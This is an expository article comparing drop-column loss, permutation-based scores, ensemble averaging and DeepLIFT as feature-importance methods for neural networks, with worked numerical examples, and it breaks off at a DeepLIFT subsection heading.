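# Drop-column loss, DeepLIFT and SHAP: what three feature-importance methods for neural networks measure

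## What it means for an input feature to matter

Feature importance methods score each input of a predictive model by how much it matters. A loan applicant may want to know which entries on a form led to a refusal, and a biologist may want to know which genes to test in the laboratory. Drop-column loss, DeepLIFT and SHAP are three common ways to compute these scores for neural networks. Drop-column loss retrains the network without one input and measures how much worse it predicts. DeepLIFT compares one prediction with the prediction the network makes when each input is set to a neutral value, and divides the difference among the inputs. SHAP divides one prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over the combinations of other inputs it could be added to.

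The three methods can rank the inputs differently on the same data even when none of them contains a mistake, because "matters" has more than one meaning. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) quote colleagues who hold that variable importance has several definitions, with tradeoffs between them, and no ground truth.

### Networks, features and loss

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xp) and returns a prediction f(x), such as a price or a probability. Each number is the value of a feature, such as the age column of a table or the brightness of one pixel. The network computes its prediction through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the predictions come close to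 the known outcomes in a set of examples.

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, a prediction of 12 for an outcome of 10 has a loss of 4. Training loss is the average over the examples used for training, and test loss is the average over examples held back. The difference matters here because a flexible network can memorize chance patterns in its training examples. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which columns of random noise appeared important when analysts computed the scores on training data.

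Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because two features are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other. For example, if X follows a bell curve centered on zero, X and X² have zero correlation even though X determines X².

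Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. An extreme case is the "exclusive or" of two coin tosses, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the outcome unless you also know how the other landed, in which case the outcome is certain.

### Use, prediction and cause

Suppose a software company wants to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, simulated 10,000 such customers, so that they knew exactly what drove renewal. Their model was a set of decision trees and not a neural network, but the distinctions are the same for both. One of its eight features was the number of bugs a customer had reported, and one can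 ask three things about it:

- Does this trained model use the feature? Yes. SHAP showed that a higher count of bug reports raised the predicted chance of renewal.
- Does the feature help to predict the outcome? Yes. Customers who need the product and use it heavily run into more bugs, report more of them, and renew more often.
- Would changing the feature in the world change the outcome? No. In the simulation, filing a report has no effect on renewal, and running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely.

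Verdinelli and Wasserman call these algorithmic, population-level and causal importance. A finance team that only wants to forecast revenue can rely on the bug reports, but they would badly mislead a team that wants to keep more customers because, read naively, they imply that engineers should introduce more bugs.

A well-trained model generally uses informative features, but it need not use all of them. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, note that a model can often predict from a subset of the informative features, and that an overfitted model relies on features that carry no information. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example of a feature that can be informative even though the model doesn't use it. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years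 from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left out body mass index, but it is correlated with the features they included and can carry information about mortality through them.

Conversely, a model can use features that don't help to predict the outcome. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome, yet the trained linear model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. The two parts of this term nearly cancel in the simulated data, so it barely affects the predictions there. But changing x1 alone by one unit shifts the prediction by 0.36.

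Which of the two meanings someone needs depends on what they want to learn. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's actual model, even if that model is odd. A cancer researcher looking for genes that govern drug response has little interest in one particular fitted model, because many others would have predicted equally well.

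DeepLIFT and SHAP analyze a trained network without changing it, so they mainly measure how the network uses a feature, although one variant, conditional SHAP, also credits a feature for what it reveals about other features. Drop-column loss measures how much a feature helps prediction. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald et al., 2026) distinguishes three targets of analysis: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produces such models from samples of a given size, and the true relationship in the population. Because drop-column loss retrains the network without the feature, it describes the learning procedure rather than a single model. Its result describes the population only to the extent that the procedure comes close to the best possible prediction.

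### What a causal answer would need

None of the three methods, in its standard form, measures what would happen if someone intervened. The renewal example shows two reasons why.

How much a customer needs the product affects both the discount they are offered and whether they renew. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and those customers leave more often. The model therefore associates discounts with lower renewal, although their true effect in the simulation is small and positive. The company has no column for customers' need for the product, so rearranging the existing columns can't correct the misleading association.

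Advertising spend is a milder case. It has no effect on renewal, but it depends on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, which both do, so the model used it as a summary of the two. The company had recorded everything that could confound the relationship, so Dillon and colleagues could adjust for those columns with double machine learning, which removes the parts of advertising and renewal that the confounders predict and relates what is left. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The adjustment was valid only because they knew from outside the data which columns to adjust for.

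*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model was built from readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and on one dataset they beat logistic regression by a wide margin. But the team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and feared that they had learned others the team could not see, so it chose logistic regression for use on patients.

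An association can support a causal reading under the right assumptions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that if a feature's values are assigned at random, as in a controlled trial, the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when changing it would change the outcome. Without randomization, a causal reading requires an argument that no hidden common cause affects both the feature and the outcome. In the renewal simulation, the state of the regional economy met that condition because it was unrelated to every other driver, and the model's pattern for it matched the true effect.

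A feature can also influence the outcome without improving a network's predictions. Suppose a drug affects the outcome only by changing blood pressure. Once the network has blood pressure as an input, adding the drug as an input doesn't improve its predictions. An analyst who equates predictive value with influence would then discard a treatment that works.

### Scores for one prediction and scores for all

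A local score measures how much a feature contributed to a single prediction, such as the prediction for one customer, while a global score measures how much it matters across the whole dataset. DeepLIFT and SHAP produce local scores, called attributions, which analysts then combine into a global ranking of features. Drop-column loss gives a global score directly.

The time since the last upgrade shows how much a feature's importance for one customer can differ from its global importance. In the formula Dillon and colleagues used to generate renewals, this feature alone can raise a 50% chance of renewal to about 94% for a customer who has just upgraded, but only to about 53% for a customer with the longest simulated time since upgrading. If a model has learned the formula, the feature should receive a large attribution for the first customer and a small one for the second. A global score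 combines these into one number, which is a poor guide to either because few customers have upgraded in the last few days.

### Relevant alone, or relevant given everything else

"Helps to predict the outcome" is still ambiguous, even when we set aside the network and causation. Ewald and colleagues classify its possible meanings by what the analyst already knows. Here, Y is the outcome, Xj is the feature of interest and X−j is all the other features.

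A feature Xj is unconditionally associated with the outcome Y if knowing it alone changes the distribution of Y. It is conditionally associated with Y given all the other features, X−j, or conditionally relevant for short, if knowing it still changes the distribution of Y once the others are known. That is, the distribution of Y given Xj and X−j differs from the distribution given X−j alone. Ewald and colleagues also allow for an intermediate version, in which the analyst knows some chosen group of other features.

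Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a panel of blood markers. She may want to know which markers are associated with the disease (unconditional association), or whether she can skip a given test without losing accuracy when she runs all the others (conditional association given the rest). She may also want to know whether three cheap tests could replace one expensive one, which falls between the other two questions. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can provide insight into more than one of these questions.

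Neither kind of association implies the other. The coin tosses above have no unconditional association with their outcome, but each is conditionally relevant, because once you know one coin, the other determines the outcome. Conversely, suppose a table lists each customer's monthly usage twice, in columns A and B, and the outcome equals A. Each column predicts the outcome perfectly, so both have the strongest possible unconditional association, but neither is conditionally relevant, because it adds no information once you know the other.

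Either column is dispensable while the other remains, but deleting both loses all the information they carry. A feature's conditional relevance depends on which other features are present, so adding a column to the table can eliminate it.

The duplicate also shows why the data alone can't tell us which features a network uses. Three networks could compute A, B, and ½A + ½B. Since A equals B in every row, they make identical predictions and have the same test loss. But on a row with A = 2 and B = 0, which never occurs in the data, they return 2, 0 and 1, because the first ignores B, the second ignores A and the third depends on both. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but near-duplicates are common, and they constrain which feature a trained network uses almost as little.

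### A three-feature example

A small artificial dataset makes it possible to compare the methods where the truth is known. It has three features, X1, X2 and X3, which jointly follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is

Y = 2·X1 + 1.5·X2 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of all three features. X2 is independent of X1 and X3. X3 does not appear in the formula, but it is correlated with X1, with a coefficient ρ between 0 and 1. There are no interactions.

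X1 and X2 are relevant in both senses. X3 is associated with Y only through X1. Someone who knows only X3 should predict 2ρ·X3, which is 1.6 when ρ = 0.8 and X3 = 1. Once X1 is known, X3 adds no information about Y, so it is not conditionally relevant. X3 also has no causal effect on Y if the formula is read as a description of how the world produces Y.

A trained network may or may not use X3. The best possible network computes 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 and ignores X3. A network that computes x1 + x3 + 1.5·x2 gives X3 the same weight as X1, and its expected squared error is higher by 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99 the difference is 0.02, which an analyst could easily overlook in a noisy dataset.

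### What each method needs and returns

The three methods require the analyst to supply different things. Drop-column loss requires the training procedure because, unlike SHAP, it does not hold the fitted model fixed (*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). DeepLIFT and SHAP require a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the analyst makes this decision by choosing a reference input for DeepLIFT or a value function for SHAP. The value function defines what the model predicts when only some features are known.

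| Method | What goes in | Retrains the network? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-column loss | Training and test data, a training procedure, a loss function | Yes, at least once per feature | One global score per feature: the rise in test loss without it |
| DeepLIFT | A trained network, one input, a reference input | No | One attribution per feature for that prediction; together they equal the prediction minus the reference prediction |
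| SHAP | A trained network, one input, a value function, usually with a sample of background data | No | One attribution per feature for that prediction; together they equal the prediction minus the average prediction |

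## Drop-column loss: retraining the network without one feature

Computing the drop-column loss of a feature j takes six steps:

1. Split the rows of the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Fix a training procedure: the network's layers, the loss function, the size of the training steps and the rule for stopping.
3. Train a network on all p features and measure its test loss.
4. Delete the column of feature j from both sets.
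5. Train a new network from fresh random weights with the same procedure, and measure its test loss on the same test rows.
6. Subtract the first test loss from the second. The difference is the score of feature j.

The analyst then restores the column and repeats steps 4 to 6 for the next feature. If the test loss is 3.0 with every feature and 3.6 without age, the score for age is 0.6.

"The same procedure" can mean reusing the settings chosen for the full table or tuning them again for the reduced one. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* reused them in its simulations, which avoids a new search for every column. But those settings may not suit the reduced table. If they don't, the retrained network's loss is higher than it needs to be, and the missing feature looks more important than it is.

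The procedure can also remove several columns at once, which Burk and colleagues call leave-one-group-out. They describe a reverse version, leave-one-covariate-in, which trains a model on a single feature and measures the improvement over a prediction that uses no features.

### The quantity behind the score

Imagine unlimited data and a network that always reaches the best possible prediction. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Without feature j, it is μ−j(x), the average outcome among cases that share all the other inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman write the drop-column loss in this ideal case as

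ψj = E[(Y − μ−j(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²] = E[(μ(X) − μ−j(X))²],

where E is the average over the population. The first form is the rise in loss. The second is the average squared gap between the two best predictions, and it equals the first because the errors of the best prediction average to zero at every x. A squared gap can't be negative, so the ideal score can't be either. It is zero when the feature never changes the average outcome once the others are known. A feature that changes only the spread of the outcome also scores zero under squared error, even though it is conditionally relevant.

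The score equals the drop in R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, multiplied by that variance: ψj = Var(Y) · (R² − R²−j). In the example above, if the outcome has a variance of 10, deleting age lowers R² from 0.70 to 0.64.

When the true relationship is linear, with coefficient βj on feature j, the formula becomes

ψj = βj² · E[(Xj − E[Xj | X−j])²].

The first factor is the squared coefficient. The second is the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the three-feature example, X2 scores 1.5² × 1 = 2.25 and X3 scores 0. X1 scores 4(1 − ρ²), which is 1.44 when ρ = 0.8. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the second factor as a distortion, since a reader could take a low score to mean that the outcome barely depends on the feature. They recommend dividing by it, which leaves βj² in the linear case. This also requires estimating how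 well the other features predict Xj, and the result is undefined when they predict it perfectly.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the same difference for measures of predictive performance other than squared error, including classification accuracy. The choice of measure can change how features rank. If a feature moves predicted probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 but never across 0.5, deleting it makes the probabilities worse but doesn't reduce accuracy.

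Whatever the measure, the score compares two networks, and the second may work quite differently from the first. Suppose the first network relies only on column A in the table that lists monthly usage twice, in columns A and B. After the analyst deletes A, the new network learns to use B and predicts just as well, so A scores 0 even though the first network depended on it entirely.

### Noise between training runs

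Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce different networks with different test losses. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. An analyst trains a network to predict house prices with all the features, without floor area, and without the month of sale, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the starting weights) for each.

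| Seed | Loss, all features | Loss without floor area | Score of floor area | Loss without month | Score of month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.01 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.43 | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| Mean | 1.01 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.01 |

Floor area clearly matters. For the month of sale, the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, so their mean has a standard error of 0.06/√5, or about 0.027, which is nearly three times the mean. If the true value is 0.01, the analyst would need about 144 seeds to reduce the standard error to half that value. Someone who trained only once, with seed 2, would report a score of 0.08.

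Using the same seed for both networks does little to remove this noise. Deleting a column changes the number of weights in the first layer, so the same seed no longer gives the same starting weights. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) define retraining so that the network keeps its shape. They leave the column in place but set it to its mean in every row, so it carries no information.

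The ideal score is never negative, but three of the scores for the month are, because of noise. A useless feature can also have a negative score repeatedly across seeds if the full network overfits to it. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, therefore read a negative score as a sign that the feature makes the model worse. Verdinelli and Wasserman's estimator avoids negative scores by averaging the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. But two networks that differ only in their seed also make different predictions, so this estimator gives a positive score even to a feature that is pure noise.

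Drop-column loss requires p + 1 trainings, one for the full network and one for each of the p features. With 50 features and five seeds, that is 255 trainings. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and retraining without each one would be largely wasted effort, because neighboring pixels carry much the same information and removing one would hardly affect the predictions.

### Why the network's own errors distort the score

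More seeds reduce the noise, but they don't remove a second error, which comes from the networks falling short of the best possible prediction. The excess risk of a network is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with the same features. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, derive the consequence for drop-column loss:

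error in the score = excess risk of the reduced network − excess risk of the full network + sampling error.

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. Each network's expected loss is the best possible loss with its features plus the network's own excess risk. The difference between the two best possible losses is the true score, so the remaining error is the difference between the two networks' excess risks.

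Excess risk arises when a network is too simple to express the true relationship, has learned from too few examples, or ended training at a poor set of weights. If the full and reduced networks had the same excess risk, it would cancel out. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) gives two reasons why it generally doesn't. The networks are trained separately, so one may reach a better solution than the other, and they have different numbers of inputs, which affects how fast they learn.

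The three-feature example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the full network computes x1 + x3 + 1.5·x2. At ρ = 0.8 its excess risk is 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Without X3, the new network has no stand-in for X1 and might learn the true formula, with an excess risk of 0. X3 then scores −0.4 instead of 0. If the reduced network instead has the higher excess risk, X3 gets a positive score and appears to matter even though it is irrelevant.

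### Averaging the networks or averaging their scores

With ten networks trained from ten seeds, the usual method is to compute the score for each network and average the ten scores. Paillard and colleagues argue instead for averaging the networks' predictions and scoring the result as one predictor (an ensemble).

Their argument rests on what averaging does to excess risk. Suppose the best prediction is 10, and two networks predict 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4 relative to the best prediction, so the average of their errors is also 4. The average of their predictions is 10, with an error of 0. Averaging scores smooths out random variation but leaves the average excess risk as it was, while averaging predictions reduces the excess risk itself. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive that the error of the ensemble's score is the error of the averaged scores multiplied by

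r + (1 − r)/B,

where B is the number of networks and r is the correlation between their outputs. Ten networks with r = 0.5 would cut the error to 55%. This exact factor requires the full and reduced networks to have the same systematic error, because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from network to network.

They tested the idea on three synthetic functions from the statistics literature, each with 20 features, most of which have little or no effect. One of them, Friedman 1, is

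Y = 10·sin(π·X0·X1) + 20·(X2 − 0.5)² + 10·X3 + 5·X4 + noise,

with 15 further columns that are unrelated to the outcome. In the other two, the features interact strongly and have correlations of 0.3. The noise had as much variance as the signal. The networks had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units, and each member of an ensemble learned from its own random resample of the training rows. As the true scores, the team took estimates from 100,000 rows.

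On all three functions, with 512 rows and 100 random seeds, scoring the ensemble gave a smaller error than averaging its members' scores. It also separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The team broke down the error on Friedman 1 and found that averaging scores could reduce the random variation more but left a large systematic error. The ensemble's advantage was larger for neural networks that differed only in their starting weights than for random forests, which average many decision trees. The advantage persisted with 100 features and a larger network.

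Paillard and colleagues ran the same comparison for SAGE, a global measure that uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in loss among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which features can be added. Drop-column loss corresponds to the case in which the feature is added last. SAGE fills in the missing features with values drawn from the data and averages the resulting predictions, without retraining the network. The error in a SAGE score is a weighted average of excess-risk differences over all the subsets of features, and the ensemble again gave more accurate scores than its members did on average. The version they tested draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. The proof for this version assumes that every combination of feature values is reasonably common, which isn't true when features are strongly correlated.

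Two tests used biological data. The first used measurements of 50 genes in 572 breast cancer patients. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the cancer's subtype, and the team shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients so that they carried no information. Ensembles of ten networks ranked the ten known genes near the top more reliably than averaged scores did. The test is easier than a real search because shuffling also removed the correlations between the 40 genes and the ten known ones, and such correlations often cause mistakes.

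The second test predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models were ten sets of boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The team first narrowed 2,922 proteins to the 50 with the strongest individual linear associations. This filter would have discarded any protein that matters only in combination with others. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, against an average of 54% for its members. The ensemble's scores and the members' averaged scores both ranked well-known markers such as leptin highly. Only the ensemble's scores clearly picked out IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, whereas their error bars largely overlapped zero in the averaged scores. Earlier research links both proteins to fat mass and insulin, which makes the finding plausible, but nobody knows the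 true ranking.

### Confidence intervals and when they fail

The test rows are enough to compute a simple confidence interval for the score. The score is the mean, over the n test rows, of the reduced network's squared error minus the full network's. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should cover the true value 95% of the time.

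Cheng and Zheng define the true value as the expected difference in loss between the two networks at hand. An interval for this value needs few assumptions, but it does not reflect variation between seeds. With a million test rows, the analyst in the house-price example would get a very narrow interval around the difference between one pair of networks, but another pair could give a quite different interval.

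Williamson and colleagues prove that the interval for the ideal score ψj is valid in large samples if two main conditions hold, along with some technical ones. First, the gap between the network's predictions and the best predictions must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Excess risk under squared error is the square of that gap, so it shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. Second, there must be a limit on how complex the networks can be. Cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the data into parts and always measures loss on a part that the network has not seen, removes the need for the second condition but not the first.

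Paillard and colleagues doubt that large networks meet the first condition. They cite theory in which the gap for such networks typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. At a rate of n^(−1/4), halving the gap takes 16 times as much data. At n^(−1/22), the rate for 20 features, it takes about four million times as much. Real data often have a simpler underlying structure that speeds up learning, but they think this is unlikely to be enough. If the condition fails, the interval is centered on the wrong value, and a larger test set only narrows it around that value.

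The interval has another problem when the true score is zero, the case that matters most to someone who wants to discard useless features. As both networks approach the same best prediction, the row-by-row differences and their variance shrink to zero, and the usual normal approximation no longer holds. Williamson and colleagues therefore estimate the two losses on separate halves of the data. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, note that this makes the test substantially less likely to detect features that matter. Williamson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the score exceeds some minimum worth caring about, since a large enough sample makes even a trivial score statistically significant.

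### Keeping the network and changing the column

Because retraining takes a lot of computation, many analysts keep the original network and disable the feature in its input. Two simple ways to do this are mean replacement, which sets the feature to its average in every row, and permutation, which shuffles its values among the rows. In both cases, the feature's score is the rise in loss.

*Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg, 2017) tested both substitutes on simulated data with 40 independent features, 20 of which affected the outcome to decreasing degrees. Among those 20, the rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99 for both methods. When the features acted only in pairs, it was still about 0.99. The substitutes can therefore rank independent features well.

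When features are correlated, replacing a feature with its mean gives a different result from retraining without it, because only a retrained network can learn to recover some of the missing information from the other features. For the linear case, Gao and colleagues show that mean replacement gives βj² times the feature's whole variance, whereas retraining gives βj² times only the part of that variance that the other features can't predict.

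The table shows what each method measures in the three-feature example with ρ = 0.8. The middle column is for the best possible network, 2·x1 + 1.5·x2. The last column is for the network x1 + x3 + 1.5·x2, which gives weight to the irrelevant X3.

| Method | Score of X1, best network | Score of X3, network that uses X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal drop-column loss | 1.44 | 0 |
| Mean replacement | 4 | 0.6 |
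| Permutation | 8 | 1.6 |
| Conditional permutation | 2.88 | 0 |

Permutation gives X1 twice the score of mean replacement because the shuffled values add variance. More seriously, both methods give a positive score to the feature in the last column, which adds no information. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, prove for linear models that a larger test set doesn't solve this. The permutation score of an irrelevant feature converges to a nonzero value if the model gives the feature some weight, the feature is correlated with others, and the weights on those others have errors that compensate for it. Their formula gives exactly the 1.6 in the table.

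Permutation can also create inputs unlike any in the training data. If a table contains age and height, shuffling the heights can produce a two-year-old who is 180 centimeters tall, and training did not constrain what the network would predict for such a row. With the duplicated columns, shuffling A makes predictions much worse for the network that computes A, somewhat worse for the one that computes ½A + ½B, and no worse for the one that computes B. These scores are not evidence about whether column A helps to predict the outcome.

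Conditional permutation is designed to meet both objections. The analyst trains a separate model to predict feature j from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. The new values keep their relationship with the other features, so a two-year-old is assigned a height normal for that age. The method assumes that the errors follow the same distribution whatever values the other features take. If heights vary much more among adults than among toddlers, some of the shuffled values will still be implausible.

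Chamma and colleagues used a deep network to predict the outcome and a random forest to predict the feature. They simulated features in ten blocks, with correlations of up to 0.8 within each block, and compared conditional permutation with ordinary permutation over 100 runs. Only conditional permutation controlled the false-positive rate.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that conditional permutation is good at identifying irrelevant features because only one of its two models has to be accurate. Shuffling an irrelevant feature has no effect if the network ignores it, and even if the network uses it, the loss stays the same on average as long as the shuffled values are realistic. Drop-column loss needs both of its networks to be accurate, or their errors to cancel. For relevant features, ordinary conditional permutation doesn't estimate ψj, as the 2.88 in the table shows, but they prove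 that an adjusted version, Sobol-CPI, does. Sobol-CPI still requires one additional model per feature, although predicting one input from the others is often easier than predicting the outcome. Paillard and colleagues found that ensembles barely improve either kind of permutation score. Both losses in the subtraction come from the same network, so most of its excess risk cancels.

### Shortcuts to the retrained network

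Some methods estimate the same quantity as drop-column loss without training each reduced network from scratch. Lazy-VI, by Gao and colleagues, starts from the full network's weights and sets feature j to its mean in the training data. It then finds the change in the weights that best corrects the resulting errors, with a penalty to keep the change small. Because the method approximates the network's output as linear in its weights near that starting point, the problem becomes a ridge regression, which can be solved directly, so the network needs only one full training. Gao and colleagues prove that for wide networks the error in the score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, under assumptions that include a strong enough penalty. Chamma and colleagues caution that the linear approximation may lose some of the guarantees of full retraining. A later paper, *Variable Importance Identification Through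 Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026), extends the approach to yes-or-no outcomes.

In *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) avoid the linear approximation. They also start from the full network's weights with the feature held constant, but then continue ordinary training for a few steps. In their experiments, this was faster than retraining and more accurate than mean replacement. However, the reduced network gets training steps that the full network never had. If the full network had not finished learning, those steps alone could lower the loss and make the feature look less important than it is.

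An analyst can avoid retraining altogether by using an ensemble. Cheng and Zheng describe an earlier method, LOCO-MP, that trains many small models, each on a random subset of the rows and a random subset of the features. The average of all the models is the full predictor, and the average of those trained without feature j is the reduced predictor. To measure the loss on a given row, the analyst uses only the models that weren't trained on that row, so a separate test set isn't needed either.

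Random subsets often miss the useful features. If 5 of 500 features matter and each model sees 20, about four in five models see none of the five. Liu and Zheng (2026, *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*) therefore sample features in rounds, favoring those that scored well in the previous round. Cheng and Zheng prove that confidence intervals remain valid in large samples under this adaptive scheme. In their simulations, it predicts much better than uniform sampling, especially with 500 features and only 200 rows. The small models in those simulations were ridge regressions, kernel ridge regressions and decision trees. The theory allows other kinds, but the scores always describe the ensemble, so they don't explain a large network that is already trained.

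Tabular foundation models remove the training step in another way. These networks come already trained on many tables. To make predictions for a new table, such a model takes the labeled rows as part of its input, and its weights don't change. To compute a drop-column score, the analyst deletes the column from the labeled rows and the test rows and runs the model again. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* compared two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees in 48 simulated settings where the ideal scores were known. When the outcome depended on the features in nonlinear ways, the rank correlation between estimated and ideal drop-column scores averaged about 0.81 for the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. When the features acted only through interactions, it averaged 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to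 0.71 for the trees.

The trees, however, were better at picking out the relevant features when the data had interactions, 50 features, 1,000 rows and correlations of 0.9. The study didn't include a neural network trained from scratch, so it can't show whether foundation models give better drop-column scores than ordinary retraining does. Each deleted column also requires another pass through the whole table. These passes took so much computation that the team scored only some of the features in the settings with 200 rows and 50 features.

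## DeepLIFT: comparing a prediction with the prediction for a reference input

Unlike drop-column loss, DeepLIFT (short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures) needs no retraining. The analyst runs the trained network on the actual input and on a reference input, such as an all-black image. DeepLIFT then works backward from the output through the layers to divide the difference between the two predictions among the input features. A single backward pass produces all the attributions, even for an image with 50,000 pixels. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed the method to correct a weakness of gradient-based scores.

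### Features that matter but have no gradient

A feature's gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as that feature changes slightly. Training software already computes gradients, so many early attribution methods used them as scores, often after multiplying each gradient by the feature's value (gradient × input).

Shrikumar and colleagues show how this can fail in a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

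h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), y = 1 − h.

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks use it as the fixed curve in their units. Here, the output y rises with i1 + i2 until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At i1 = i2 = 1 the unit is saturated, meaning that a small change in either input has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Setting one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other still brings the sum to 1, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. A method that removes one input at a time misses this joint effect for the same reason that drop-column loss gives a score of zero to each of two duplicate columns.

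Gradients can also jump. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the unit's output has barely risen above 0. The difference between the output and its value at x = 0 instead grows continuously from 0.

### Contributions and multipliers

DeepLIFT makes this comparison for every unit in the network. Let t be the output of a unit for the actual input and t⁰ its output for the reference input. The unit's difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT assigns each input xi of the unit a contribution C(xi → t), and these contributions must add up to the difference:

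C(x1 → t) + … + C(xn → t) = Δt.

When t is the network's prediction and the xi are its features, this is completeness, which means the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. Completeness alone doesn't determine the individual attributions. In the saturated network, the two attributions must sum to 1, but they could be ½ and ½ or 1 and 0.

The multiplier m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx is the contribution per unit of difference in the input. It resembles a gradient, but it describes the whole step from the reference to the actual value instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. If the features xi feed into hidden units yj, which feed into an output z, then

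m(xi → z) = Σj m(xi → yj) · m(yj → z).

DeepLIFT therefore only needs rules for how a unit's immediate inputs contribute to it. The chain rule combines the results layer by layer into a multiplier for each feature. The feature's attribution is that multiplier times Δxi.

The final multiplication can reverse a ranking. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model in which a person's capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger multiplier, so the next dollar should go there. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the total and the second for $10,000.

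Two rules are enough for a basic version of DeepLIFT:

- **Linear rule.** If y = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, the contribution of xi is wi·Δxi, so its multiplier is wi. The constant b is the same in both runs and cancels out.
- **Rescale rule.** If y = f(z), where f is a curve such as ReLU, z is the only input and receives the whole difference. Its multiplier is Δy/Δz. When Δz is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

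In the saturated network, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 at the reference input (i1 = i2 = 0) to −1 at the actual input. By the Linear rule, each input contributes −1 to this change. The hidden unit h falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½, and each input contributes −½ to the change in h. Because y = 1 − h, each input gets an attribution of ½, and the two add up to the full difference of 1 in y.

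### When inputs cancel inside a unit

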